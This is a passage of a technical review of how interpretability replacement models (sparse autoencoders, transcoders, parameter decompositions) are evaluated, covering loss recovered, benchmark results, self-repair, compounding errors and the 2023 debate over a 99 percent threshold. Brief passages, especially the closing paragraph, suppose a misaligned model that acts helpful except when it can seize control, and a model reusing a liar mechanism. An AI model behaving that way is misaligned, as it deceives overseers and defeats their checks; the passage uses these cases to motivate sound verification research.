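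The participant who raised this idea doubted it would make the work easier. Solving these problems uses many parts of the model, so reaching 40 percent would be hard for much the same reason as reaching a very high score on web text. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the dialogue, later cautioned that keeping 80 percent of a task score is much harder than recovering 80 percent of the loss on web text, because task performance is so sensitive to errors.

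If the baseline's loss is 5.6 nats above the model's, recovering 80 percent of the loss allows a gap of 1.12 nats per token. If a program has 50 tokens that have to be right and the model can't repair a mistake, keeping 80 percent of the success rate allows a total gap of only 0.22 nats, or 0.0045 nats per token, which is about 250 times stricter. Greenblatt also gave reasons why some tasks might be easier to explain than web text, for instance if people can do them as well as models can.

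The argument also depends on replacing the whole model. If a researcher replaces only one layer, the other layers can supply the ability that the explanation is supposed to contain. Another proposal in the dialogue avoids this by adding the explanation to the weaker model, which lacks the ability, and testing whether that model's score rises 80 percent of the way to the stronger one's. The participants thought this would probably fail with the methods of the time, and one said that even learning how a 2-billion-parameter model writes code would be very hard.

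They also considered hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where a researcher would look for a small circuit that preserves 80 percent of the large model's advantage. Neel Nanda's side was more hopeful about finding one, but factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers. Even a small circuit wouldn't be an explanation by itself, since someone would still have to say what its parts do.

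### Benchmark scores with autoencoders inserted

Few papers report how benchmark scores change when a substitute is running. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) does so for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with a sparse autoencoder inserted into the residual stream at a single layer, by default layer 12. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's scores, taking chance as 25 percent.

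| Model and benchmark | Original score | Score with autoencoder | Share of the margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 11% |

Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell, but by only 1 to 3.6 points, and each score had a standard error of 1.5 to 1.7 points. Another autoencoder that the team trained for layer 12 of the 2B model left a loss gap of about 0.12 nats, which gives a sense of the gap involved.

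With the autoencoder inserted, the 9B model still beats the intact 2B model on MMLU by 15 points, keeping 72 percent of its original lead. At face value, this passes the test from the 2023 dialogue, but the team replaced only one layer, so the lead could come from the rest of the 9B model.

Replacing more layers soon makes benchmarks uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 nats with one autoencoder inserted, 3.55 with three and 9.88 with five, which is worse than predicting from token frequencies alone. Retraining the model around the autoencoders reduces the added loss considerably, but the researcher is then explaining a slightly different model.

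A high percentage of loss recovered can also hide a complete failure on a task. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a chat model that accepts images. The layers ranged from 8 to 24, and the training data were images and their captions. On held-out captions, the loss recovered relative to zeroed activations was fairly competitive with results for text-only models.

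The team then tested the model on three sets of questions about images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. When the autoencoder replaced only the activations at image tokens, accuracy fell slightly. When it replaced the activations at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model couldn't give a coherent answer. The researchers think this is probably because the autoencoders were trained mostly on captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks contain complex multiple-choice questions. The zeroing baseline probably also made the first result look better than it was. The autoencoders also used very few active features, about five per token.

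### A reasoning model running on its own text

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test of a reasoning model. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and QwQ-32B, two open models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Each started as a base model, which its developers then trained to reason.

The team tried to explain only how the reasoning model's MLPs differ from the base model's. At every layer, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP with the base model's and added a small transcoder, the adapter, beside it. The adapter learns to supply the difference between the two MLPs as a sparse sum of features. The attention layers and embeddings still come from the reasoning model. Without the adapters, this hybrid shows little sign of reasoning.

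They first compared predictions on 5 million tokens written by the 7B reasoning model. They then had the replacement models answer questions from four benchmarks of competition maths and graduate-level science, and counted how often the output degenerated into repetition. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

| What runs | Tokens where the top prediction differs from the original's | Degenerate answers, average | Degenerate answers, AIME 2025 |
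|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ordinary MLPs retrained to match it | 8.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Adapters, about 10 active features | 9.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Adapters, about 0.1 active features | 13.6% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% | 44.3% |

AIME is a maths competition for American high-school students. The 7B model's answers to it are about 13,000 tokens long, so even the best adapters would rank a different token first about 1,200 times per answer. The replacement models still usually stayed coherent. One with about 1.4 active features per token averaged 55.2 percent over the four benchmarks, versus 29.4 percent for the hybrid. With QwQ-32B, the adapters nearly matched the original's accuracy.

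So most of the differences do no harm, and a calculation that treats every one as fatal would be far too pessimistic. But longer answers did fail more often. With 1.4 active features, 17.7 percent of AIME answers degenerated, compared with 2.4 percent on MATH-500, where answers average about 4,000 tokens. AIME answers are longer, but the questions are also harder, so length may not be the only cause. Accuracy is also higher than it would be if degenerate answers counted as failures, because the team cut each one where the repetition began and tried to read an answer from the text before it.

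Accuracy can stay the same while behaviour changes a lot. Hu and colleagues found 5,623 features, about 2.5 percent of the total, that together make the 7B model reconsider and write words such as "wait". Removing them from the adapters more than halved the length of the responses, but accuracy didn't change on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 percent on the fourth, AIME 2025. The three unchanged scores would therefore be little help in judging whether the replacement reasons in the same way as the original.

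These are the best results for any interpreted replacement of a reasoning model, but the adapters explain only what post-training changed in the MLPs. The base model's MLPs and all the attention layers remain unexplained. The adapters could be useful to someone who suspects that post-training introduced a dangerous property, but they aren't enough to vouch for the whole model, since a disposition could come from the base model or from a change in attention.

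### The tokens that reinforcement learning changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's predictions almost unchanged. An average over tokens can therefore be a poor summary of how much of the change a replacement has kept. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, on text that the trained versions had written. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions with a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98 percent with a more restrictive method, SimpleRL.

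To test whether the remaining positions accounted for the gains, the team had one model write the answer and the other choose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. The table shows how many tokens had to change on AIME 2024, excluding swaps that produced the same token.

| Training method | Score before and after training | Trained model's tokens needed to reach its score | Base model's tokens needed to erase the gain |
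|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% → 25.5% | 3.9% (38 per answer) | 5.0% (29 per answer) |
| DAPO | 8.2% → 44.8% | 7.8% (280 per answer) | 10.1% (173 per answer) |

Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable but gradually led the reasoning astray. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's preferred token was already among the base model's top three choices over 80 percent of the time with DAPO and over 90 percent with SimpleRL.

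Suppose a replacement model matches the DAPO-trained model exactly on 90 percent of tokens and uses the base model's predictions for the rest. If the divergence on the remaining 10 percent were 0.2 nats, an illustrative figure, the average over all tokens would be 0.02 nats. The replacement could have lost nearly everything that reinforcement learning added and still have an average that looks good.

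The adapters in the previous experiment preferred a different token at a similar rate, 9 to 14 percent, and kept much of the reasoning model's ability. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on top predictions and the other on sampled tokens, and the models differ. But together they suggest that we can learn little about a replacement from its rate of disagreement until we know which tokens it gets wrong. The swaps were made at exactly the positions where the trained and base models disagreed most, and a replacement's errors may be less concentrated there.

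A better baseline would help. Since the developer has both the post-trained model and the base model, it could measure:

post-training recovered = 1 − (divergence of replacement from original) / (divergence of base model from original)

This is loss recovered on the original's own text, with the base model as the baseline. A replacement that behaved like the base model would score zero, however small its average divergence. A similar calculation for the 7B reasoning model can use disagreement in the top prediction. The base model disagreed with it on 39.2 percent of tokens. Against that baseline, the best adapters recovered 77 percent of the difference and the hybrid recovered 27 percent. Recovery is still an average, so a developer would also want the divergence at the changed positions and the task score.

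The Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. The 7B reasoning model learned by imitating a larger model, which may partly explain why it disagreed with its base model so often. An average should therefore be less misleading for models trained by imitation than for those trained by reinforcement learning.

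### What nobody has measured

Researchers still rely heavily on ordinary text to check interpretability tools for chat models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3, which have up to 27 billion parameters, on responses the models had written. But its evaluations used pretraining text by default, and it reports no benchmark scores with the autoencoders inserted. It also points out that the field has no agreed measure of autoencoder quality.

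*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines safety behaviour in chat models, measured the loss its autoencoders recovered on Wikipedia articles and on a mixture of 64 percent general text and 35 percent chat. The scores were high on both, but they don't show whether a model would still refuse a harmful request with the autoencoder in place.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) came closer to normal use by measuring the change in loss while a chat-tuned diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens, responded to instructions. Autoencoders trained on the base model did about as well on the chat-tuned model as autoencoders trained on it directly, except at the deepest layer. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) studied reasoning in two instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, but added the autoencoder's error back to preserve performance. Adding the error back also removes the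 gap.

Long conversations are harder still. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for the neurons behind expressions of distress in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. The model originally expressed distress over three turns, as a user kept rejecting its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. To save tokens, the researchers condensed the conversation into one short prompt and steered the model towards distress. They found relevant neurons, but the experiment doesn't show how well those neurons would reproduce the behaviour in a real conversation.

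No one has published results for a frontier model with an interpreted replacement running, whether a benchmark score, a divergence on the model's own reasoning, or a success rate on agentic tasks. The well-known GPT-4 figure of 10 percent expresses loss as equivalent pretraining compute and covers one layer. The largest models in the experiments above have 27 and 32 billion parameters.

Cost alone doesn't explain the absence. Training each set of adapters for QwQ-32B took a little over eight days on three GPUs, and a frontier developer could afford a much larger run. Outside researchers can't run the test for them, because it requires access to the model's weights and, for adapters, to the version from before post-training.

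## Whether the gap is missing mechanism or damage from the test

A replacement model can predict text worse than the original because of missing mechanism, meaning that the explanation leaves out some of the original's computation. It can also do worse because of damage from the test, meaning that the substitution puts the network into states that did not occur in training and that the remaining layers handle badly.

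For example, a dictionary with no feature for the gender of a name is missing mechanism, and later layers may lack the information they need to choose between "he" and "she". But a dictionary can have all the right features and still write them too weakly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, were about 10 percent smaller than the real activations. If a later neuron fires only above a certain level, a slightly weak signal could keep it from firing.

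The average loss doesn't show whether the gap comes from missing mechanism or from damage done by the test. A replacement may have the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, but that model's layers were trained together, while the replacement's later layers were trained on activations they no longer receive.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without learning the features behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, suggests that this could happen in real models because an autoencoder learns patterns that help describe the activations, which may not be the patterns the model's computations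 use.

### Structure in the errors

If an autoencoder has missed real features, its errors (the activations minus their reconstructions) should contain structure. Engels and colleagues looked for this structure in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

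The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. A similar fit explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the errors' size. The cosine similarity between the predicted errors and the activations was only about 0.5. If weak reconstructions alone made the errors predictable, the two would point in the same direction.

Engels and colleagues then split each error into a linear part, which the linear map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. The linear part was smaller for larger dictionaries with the same number of active features. This suggests that much of the linear part consists of features that the smaller dictionaries hadn't learned, which supports the missing-mechanism reading. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew.

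The nonlinear part is harder to interpret. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part, and its features scored about 5 points lower on an automated interpretability test. A more thorough search for the best features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of features isn't the main cause of the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part might be real computation that doesn't fit a sum of directions, or distortion that the autoencoder introduces.

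Both parts affect the model's predictions. When the team added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This doesn't show whether the gap is missing mechanism or damage from the test, because adding back any part of the error brings the activation closer to the original, which both restores lost information and reduces damage.

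### Errors that hurt more than random ones

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced GPT-2 Small's residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio was still above two when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so the difference didn't come from errors building up over a passage. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

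Missing features could cause the extra harm, because an error that removes a feature points along a direction the model uses. But a comment on Gurnee's post points out that a dictionary with the right features could have the same problem. If the dictionary gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors also lie along directions the model is sensitive to.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random errors were too mild a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while random errors spread evenly over all of them. For a more realistic error, they took the difference between two activations from other texts and scaled it to the same length. They also tried differences between artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Both did about as much harm as the autoencoder's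 errors, although the match varied considerably between layers. Autoencoder errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful for their size when compared with errors in directions where activations normally vary. This removes a reason to suspect a special kind of damage, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary harm comes from missing information.

GPT-2's tolerance of small errors somewhat supports the damage reading. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim saw this pattern when they gradually increased the size of an error, with predictions changing little at first and then much faster. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features and found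 no such plateaus around them, even after matching several statistics of real activations. If reconstructions lack plateaus too, small further errors would change the network's output more. But the artificial activations didn't come from real passages, so reconstructions of real text may tolerate errors better.

### Errors that compound across layers

Damage should grow when one autoencoder's output feeds another, because each was trained on undistorted activations. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ReSAE* by replacing several layers in two ways. In the clean-input test, each autoencoder reads the activation that the unmodified model would produce. In the sequential test, each one reads the activation that the altered network produces, as it would in an ordinary replacement model.

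The team also introduced a new kind of autoencoder. Much of the information at one layer carries over from earlier layers, so they fitted a linear map from each chosen layer to the next and trained the later autoencoder only on what the map couldn't predict. When they replaced the residual stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with 320 active features per layer, the most they tried, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 nats. This 0.138-nat gap comes from the clean-input test, so it excludes the effect of passing distorted activations to later autoencoders.

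That effect was large in Gemma-2-9B, where the team replaced four to seven layers. The gap was 0.026 to 0.058 nats with clean inputs and 0.743 to 1.093 nats in the sequential test. More than 90% of the sequential gap therefore appeared only when the substitutes took their inputs from one another.

Not all of this is damage, because clean inputs also restore any information that earlier autoencoders lost. In the sequential test, information that the first autoencoder drops may never be recovered, and each later one can lose more. The clean-input gap therefore understates missing mechanism, while the sequential gap includes both missing mechanism and damage.

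The sequential gap also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the substitutes. With ordinary autoencoders in the same Gemma layers and the same number of active features, it was 1.591 to 2.371 nats, about twice the gap with the new ones. On Pythia, the new autoencoders reconstructed less of the activations' variance than ordinary ones did, but preserved more of the model's performance once they had enough active features. Poduval and colleagues think this is because their autoencoders receive inputs closer to those they were trained on. If so, much of the extra gap with ordinary autoencoders came from avoidable damage.

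### Retraining the model around a substitute

If a gap is mostly damage, a little retraining should repair it. Chen and colleagues inserted a fixed autoencoder into Gemma 2 models. They then trained small adjustments called low-rank adapters in the layers after it to bring the predictions closer to the original model's. After only 15 million tokens of training, the adapters had closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap.

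Some details suggest that the adapters repair damage from the test. In Gemma 2 2B, adapters in just the next layer achieved 88 percent of the improvement from adapters in all the later layers, so a fairly simple correction may be enough. The activations after the autoencoder also moved slightly closer to those of the original model. They would probably have moved further away if the adapters had found a completely different way to make the same predictions.

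But the network could also have relearned what the explanation missed. The later layers receive only what comes through the reconstruction, but they can learn to infer the dropped information from what remains. Suppose the dictionary drops the gender associated with "Janelle" but keeps a feature for the name. A retrained layer could learn that "she" usually follows this name. The loss would fall, but the new computation would be in the adapters, so the dictionary would explain no more than before.

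The 30 to 55 percent result therefore doesn't estimate how much of the gap was damage. Some of the improvement may be relearning, and some of the remaining gap may be damage that longer training would repair, since the adapters were still improving when training stopped. The loss also got worse on 37 percent of tokens, so the adapters didn't simply return the model to its original behaviour.

The case for damage is stronger when several autoencoders run at once. With seven in Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 15 million tokens reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. That is very little text from which to relearn 5 nats' worth of language, so most of that loss was probably damage from the test. But the adapters could change the layers before an autoencoder as well as those after it, so earlier layers might have learned to send information through features that used to represent something else.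 The old labels for those features would then be wrong, even though the loss had improved.

### Self-repair

Damage from the test makes the loss gap larger than the missing mechanism alone would. The rest of the network can also make the gap smaller by compensating for what the explanation leaves out.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They then replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, the replacement reduced the answer's score by less than the layer had directly added.

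Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. They measured it with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A test that measured only the output would detect two fifths of the head's direct contribution.

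The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and the model sometimes overcorrected and did better without the head. Repair doesn't always come from another component taking over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of it to normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalization amplifies everything left, including existing support for the correct token.

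An explanation can therefore omit a component that the original model relies on and still leave only a small gap. Self-repair is probably a bigger problem when researchers replace only one layer, because the rest of the network can still compensate. This makes a small single-layer gap weaker evidence that an explanation has captured nearly everything at that layer.

### An adversarial test

In the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, removing random amounts of the pieces rated as unneeded raised the loss by 0.13 nats. A harsher, adversarial test uses an optimizer to search for the amounts that raise the loss most, without removing any piece that the ratings protect. The table shows how the loss rose as the search continued.

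| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats, so by 160 steps the altered model is confidently wrong. Pieces that seem unneeded when the researchers remove random amounts of them can matter greatly in certain combinations.

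Bushnaq and colleagues want some robustness to this test because it rules out explanations that only copy the model's outputs. For example, a lookup table with a separate piece for every passage in the training data would leave no loss gap on that data, but switching on pieces that belong to other passages would ruin its predictions. Robustness also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains how the model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, both sets should still work when they run together.

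They don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Circuits that the model isn't using on a passage can still add small amounts of random interference. This hardly matters in normal operation, but an optimizer can search for a combination in which the interference adds up. A decomposition could then fail the test even if it correctly described the computation the model normally relies on.

The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence of interference in a trained model. It rewrote a one-layer model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85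 percent raised it by 0.1. An explanation could therefore omit most of this model's connections without missing much that helps it predict text.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by the removals that people would realistically make when they study or edit a model. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that future decompositions can be substantially more robust. The divergence of 40.2 after 320 steps could be mostly interference. The divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps is harder to attribute to interference, because such a short search is less likely to find rare combinations. Some of the pieces with low ratings may contribute to the model's computation.

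### Measurements that would separate the two readings

Researchers could retrain the later layers for longer, until the loss stopped falling, while keeping the autoencoder and all the earlier layers fixed. Most of the remaining gap would then probably be information missing from the reconstruction. To find out how much of the improvement was relearning, they could train the adapters on English prose and test them on computer code. A correction for weak or distorted activations should help with both, while new knowledge about English names should not help with code.

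When replacements cover several layers, researchers could train each later autoencoder on the distorted activations that the earlier substitutes produce. If the sequential gap shrank with dictionary size and the number of active features unchanged, unfamiliar inputs probably caused part of the original gap. Publishing the clean-input gap alongside the sequential one would show how much of the total arises because later substitutes receive the output of earlier ones.

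Engels and colleagues showed that the linear part of the error shrinks as a dictionary grows. Researchers could test for missing features by measuring whether the loss gap shrinks too, with the number of active features held constant. If the gap shrank because the larger dictionary had added a recognisable feature, the smaller one had missed a mechanism. A gap that levelled off would need another explanation, such as distortion or computation that autoencoders can't represent.

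To detect self-repair, researchers can remove a component while holding the outputs of later components at their original values. The later components then can't compensate, so the change in the model's output shows the removed component's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda used a version of this test to isolate the effect of normalization.

Researchers could also compare the replacement, token by token, with an earlier checkpoint of the original model that has the same average loss. If both fail on the same rare facts and difficult inferences, the replacement probably lacks abilities that the original learned late in training. If the replacement fails on easy tokens that the checkpoint predicts well, either the substitution has broken something or the dictionary lacks a common feature. Adding a feature for the suspected mechanism and measuring the loss on those tokens again would help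 distinguish the two.

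## Proposed thresholds and the argument for 99 percent

The best-known proposal is that an explanation should recover about 99 percent of a large model's loss. Ryan Greenblatt made it in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong dialogue published on 1 December 2023. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that interpretability could show a model to be safe, while Neel Nanda was more hopeful. Greenblatt called the figure "napkin math" but gave an argument for it.

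### How the dialogue reached 99 percent

Greenblatt complained that existing work explained very little of models' performance, which suggested it was far from useful. Nanda agreed that the work wasn't yet useful for much outside interpretability, but thought explaining an important part of a model, or its gist, might be enough.

Nanda's best example of a well-understood component was the copy-suppression head. A loose explanation of the head scored 77 percent, and a more specific one scored 30 to 40 percent. Shlegeris replied that 30 to 40 percent was not a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". Greenblatt suggested a standard of about 99 percent. Shlegeris later asked why anyone should take scores around 50 percent as a sign of progress.

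Greenblatt had in mind a human-understandable explanation of a whole language model. Greenblatt would judge it by its absolute loss on ordinary text and by how much training compute a model would need to reach that loss, because the goal is to explain what separates GPT-4 from GPT-2 Small. Nanda was not convinced that anything like 99 percent was necessary, and would have been notably less optimistic about the field if it were. Nanda expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99 percent extremely hard to reach.

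Greenblatt's answer amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. The dangerous abilities are those that strong models have and weak models lack.
2. If an explanation recovers less than about 98 percent of GPT-4's loss, against a token-frequency or token-pair baseline, the replacement model predicts text no better than GPT-3.5.
3. Such an explanation may therefore cover only parts that never raised a safety concern.
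4. So it can't vouch for GPT-4.

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but disputed what follows from it. Greenblatt thought the argument mattered most for ambitious uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model for scheming. The argument is not an objection to using interpretability to find a problem.

### Whether the danger lies in new abilities

Shlegeris justified the first step by arguing that if interpretability is to make future, transformative models safe, it has to deal with properties that today's models don't have. By December 2023, the public had also been using GPT-3.5 for a year, which was some evidence that its abilities were not catastrophic.

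The step is more convincing for abilities than for dispositions. In a comment on the dialogue, Roger Dearnaley points out that a language model has to represent skilled liars, because human writing is full of them. The model might then use the same mechanism in its own behaviour. A weaker model could contain that mechanism too, and a dangerous model might differ only by a small change in when it runs. An explanation that recovers 90 percent of the loss could already include the mechanism, and the change could still be missing at 99.9 percent.

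The first step also needs updating for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Many of the abilities they have and GPT-3.5 lacked barely affect their loss on web text, so a threshold for that loss separates new abilities from old ones less well than it did for GPT-4.

### Whether 98 percent was right for GPT-4

Greenblatt warned that the 98 percent figure was a rough estimate that needed checking. OpenAI has not published the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on web text, so outsiders can only test whether the estimate is plausible.

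The model in the earlier compute example had a reducible loss of 0.2 nats. Its token-frequency baseline was 5.6 nats worse, and a token-pair baseline would be about 3.5 nats worse. Two percent of these differences is 0.11 and 0.07 nats. Under the original Chinchilla constants, replacement models with those gaps would match models trained with 6 and 14 percent of the compute, respectively. The second step therefore holds if GPT-4 had roughly 7 to 18 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which is believable for successive generations.

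The re-estimated constants make 98 percent look too lenient. With them, the same gaps correspond to roughly a 40- to 160-fold difference in compute. If GPT-4 had ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, an explanation would already fall to GPT-3.5's level at about 99 percent.

A score of 99 percent against zeroed activations, which add 11 nats in the earlier example, leaves a gap of 0.11 nats. That is only 98 percent in Greenblatt's terms, the level at which GPT-4 would perform like GPT-3.5. In a more extreme case, *Dmitry's Koan* uses a transformer with random weights as the baseline and argues that counts of three- or four-token sequences then "explain" almost all the loss of an 80-billion-parameter model. "Almost all" may be too strong, since with the illustrative losses used earlier, token pairs would recover about 60 percent against uniform guessing. Even 60 percent is a lot for a table of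 counts, which is not an explanation of the model.

Greenblatt's argument also implies that even a replacement scoring 99 percent would lose half of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. If a score of 98 percent matches GPT-3.5's loss, then 99 percent falls halfway between the losses of the two models. Recovering 95 percent of the lead takes a score of 99.9 percent.

If researchers always compare a model with its immediate predecessor, the threshold rises as models get stronger. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, so the difference in loss between generations shrinks too. A threshold of 98 percent for GPT-4 becomes 98.6 percent for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and 99.0 percent for one with a hundred times. If GPT-3.5 stayed the comparison, the threshold for the strongest model would fall to about 96 percent. An explanation could then meet the threshold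 while leaving out nearly everything that models had learned since GPT-3.5.

### What an explanation below the threshold could contain

Nanda objected mainly to the third step, arguing that the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. An incomplete explanation might still include those places. Nanda cited work by Michaud and colleagues on the Pythia models, but acknowledged that these are much smaller than GPT-3.5. In the Pythia models, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, so the evidence for a few crucial places is weak.

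Suppose Nanda is right, and GPT-4's whole lead of 0.112 nats over GPT-3.5 comes from 5 percent of tokens, with a lead of 2.24 nats on each. One replacement model could fall to GPT-3.5's level on those 5 percent and match GPT-4 on the rest. Another could match GPT-4 on those 5 percent and be 0.118 nats worse on each of the rest. Both would recover 98 percent of the loss, but only the second would capture what sets GPT-4 apart from GPT-3.5.

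Greenblatt had already allowed for this by claiming only that the score can't tell the two apart, so the third step survives.

Nanda's point also gives a reason to doubt high scores. If the whole gap falls on the crucial tokens, an explanation that recovers 99 percent of the loss can still be no better than GPT-3.5 on half of them, and one that recovers 99.9 percent can be no better on one in twenty. A researcher with access to both models could settle this by measuring the loss gap separately on the tokens where GPT-4's lead is largest.

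Arthur Conmy gave two other reasons for worrying less about the 98 percent figure in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. He argued that loss on all text doesn't matter if researchers use autoencoders only to explain narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed that explaining most of GPT-4's performance on a task that GPT-3.5 does badly would be significant. Conmy also argued that safety-relevant abilities might appear abruptly between one model generation and the next. A replacement for the newer model could then predict text worse than the older model does and still have an ability the older model lacks. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would make a qualitative difference.

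### How much of the gap to forgive

Nanda also suggested that some of the lost performance came from "clumsiness in our ablations". Replacing a component with its average can change the scale of the activations that later layers receive, and replacing it with activations from another text can add unrelated information. Two attention heads may partly cancel each other out, so changing one leaves the other's effect too strong. Shlegeris asked why anyone should blame the test when the explanation might be wrong in an important way.

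Greenblatt was willing, at least in theory, to let researchers retrain the rest of the model around the explanation. Chen and colleagues later did this for autoencoders and closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap, although part of that improvement may have come from the model relearning what the autoencoder had dropped.

Allowing for damage caused by the test only helps an explanation that already scores close to the threshold. If damage accounts for half the gap between the score and 100 percent, an explanation that scores 98 percent is missing mechanism responsible for 1 percent of the loss, and arguably meets Greenblatt's 99 percent standard. An explanation that scores 90 percent would meet it only if damage accounted for nine tenths of the gap.

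### Stricter thresholds

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking that none of them is deceptive. Nanda was pessimistic about it, and thought it would probably need a higher threshold, "a 99.9% style bar", before anyone could be confident that a model was safe.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that Greenblatt's 99 percent was a reasonable everyday rule, but "many nines might be needed if there's a lot of bits involved". Wentworth wants interpretability to find small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of the computation, so that researchers can rule out the influence of everything else. The remaining 1 percent can undermine that conclusion if a lot of information passes through it.

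In the example, recovering 99 percent of the loss leaves a gap of 0.056 nats per token, which adds up to 56 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. To keep the total to 0.1 nats, an explanation would have to recover 99.998 percent of the loss for that text and 99.99998 percent for one of 100,000 tokens.

The strictest threshold is 100 percent of the loss explained on every possible input. A misaligned model could behave as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize control. The explanation "this model behaves as a helpful assistant" would then predict its behavior perfectly on ordinary text. Nobody can list in advance the inputs on which the model would behave differently, so a guarantee would have to cover every input.

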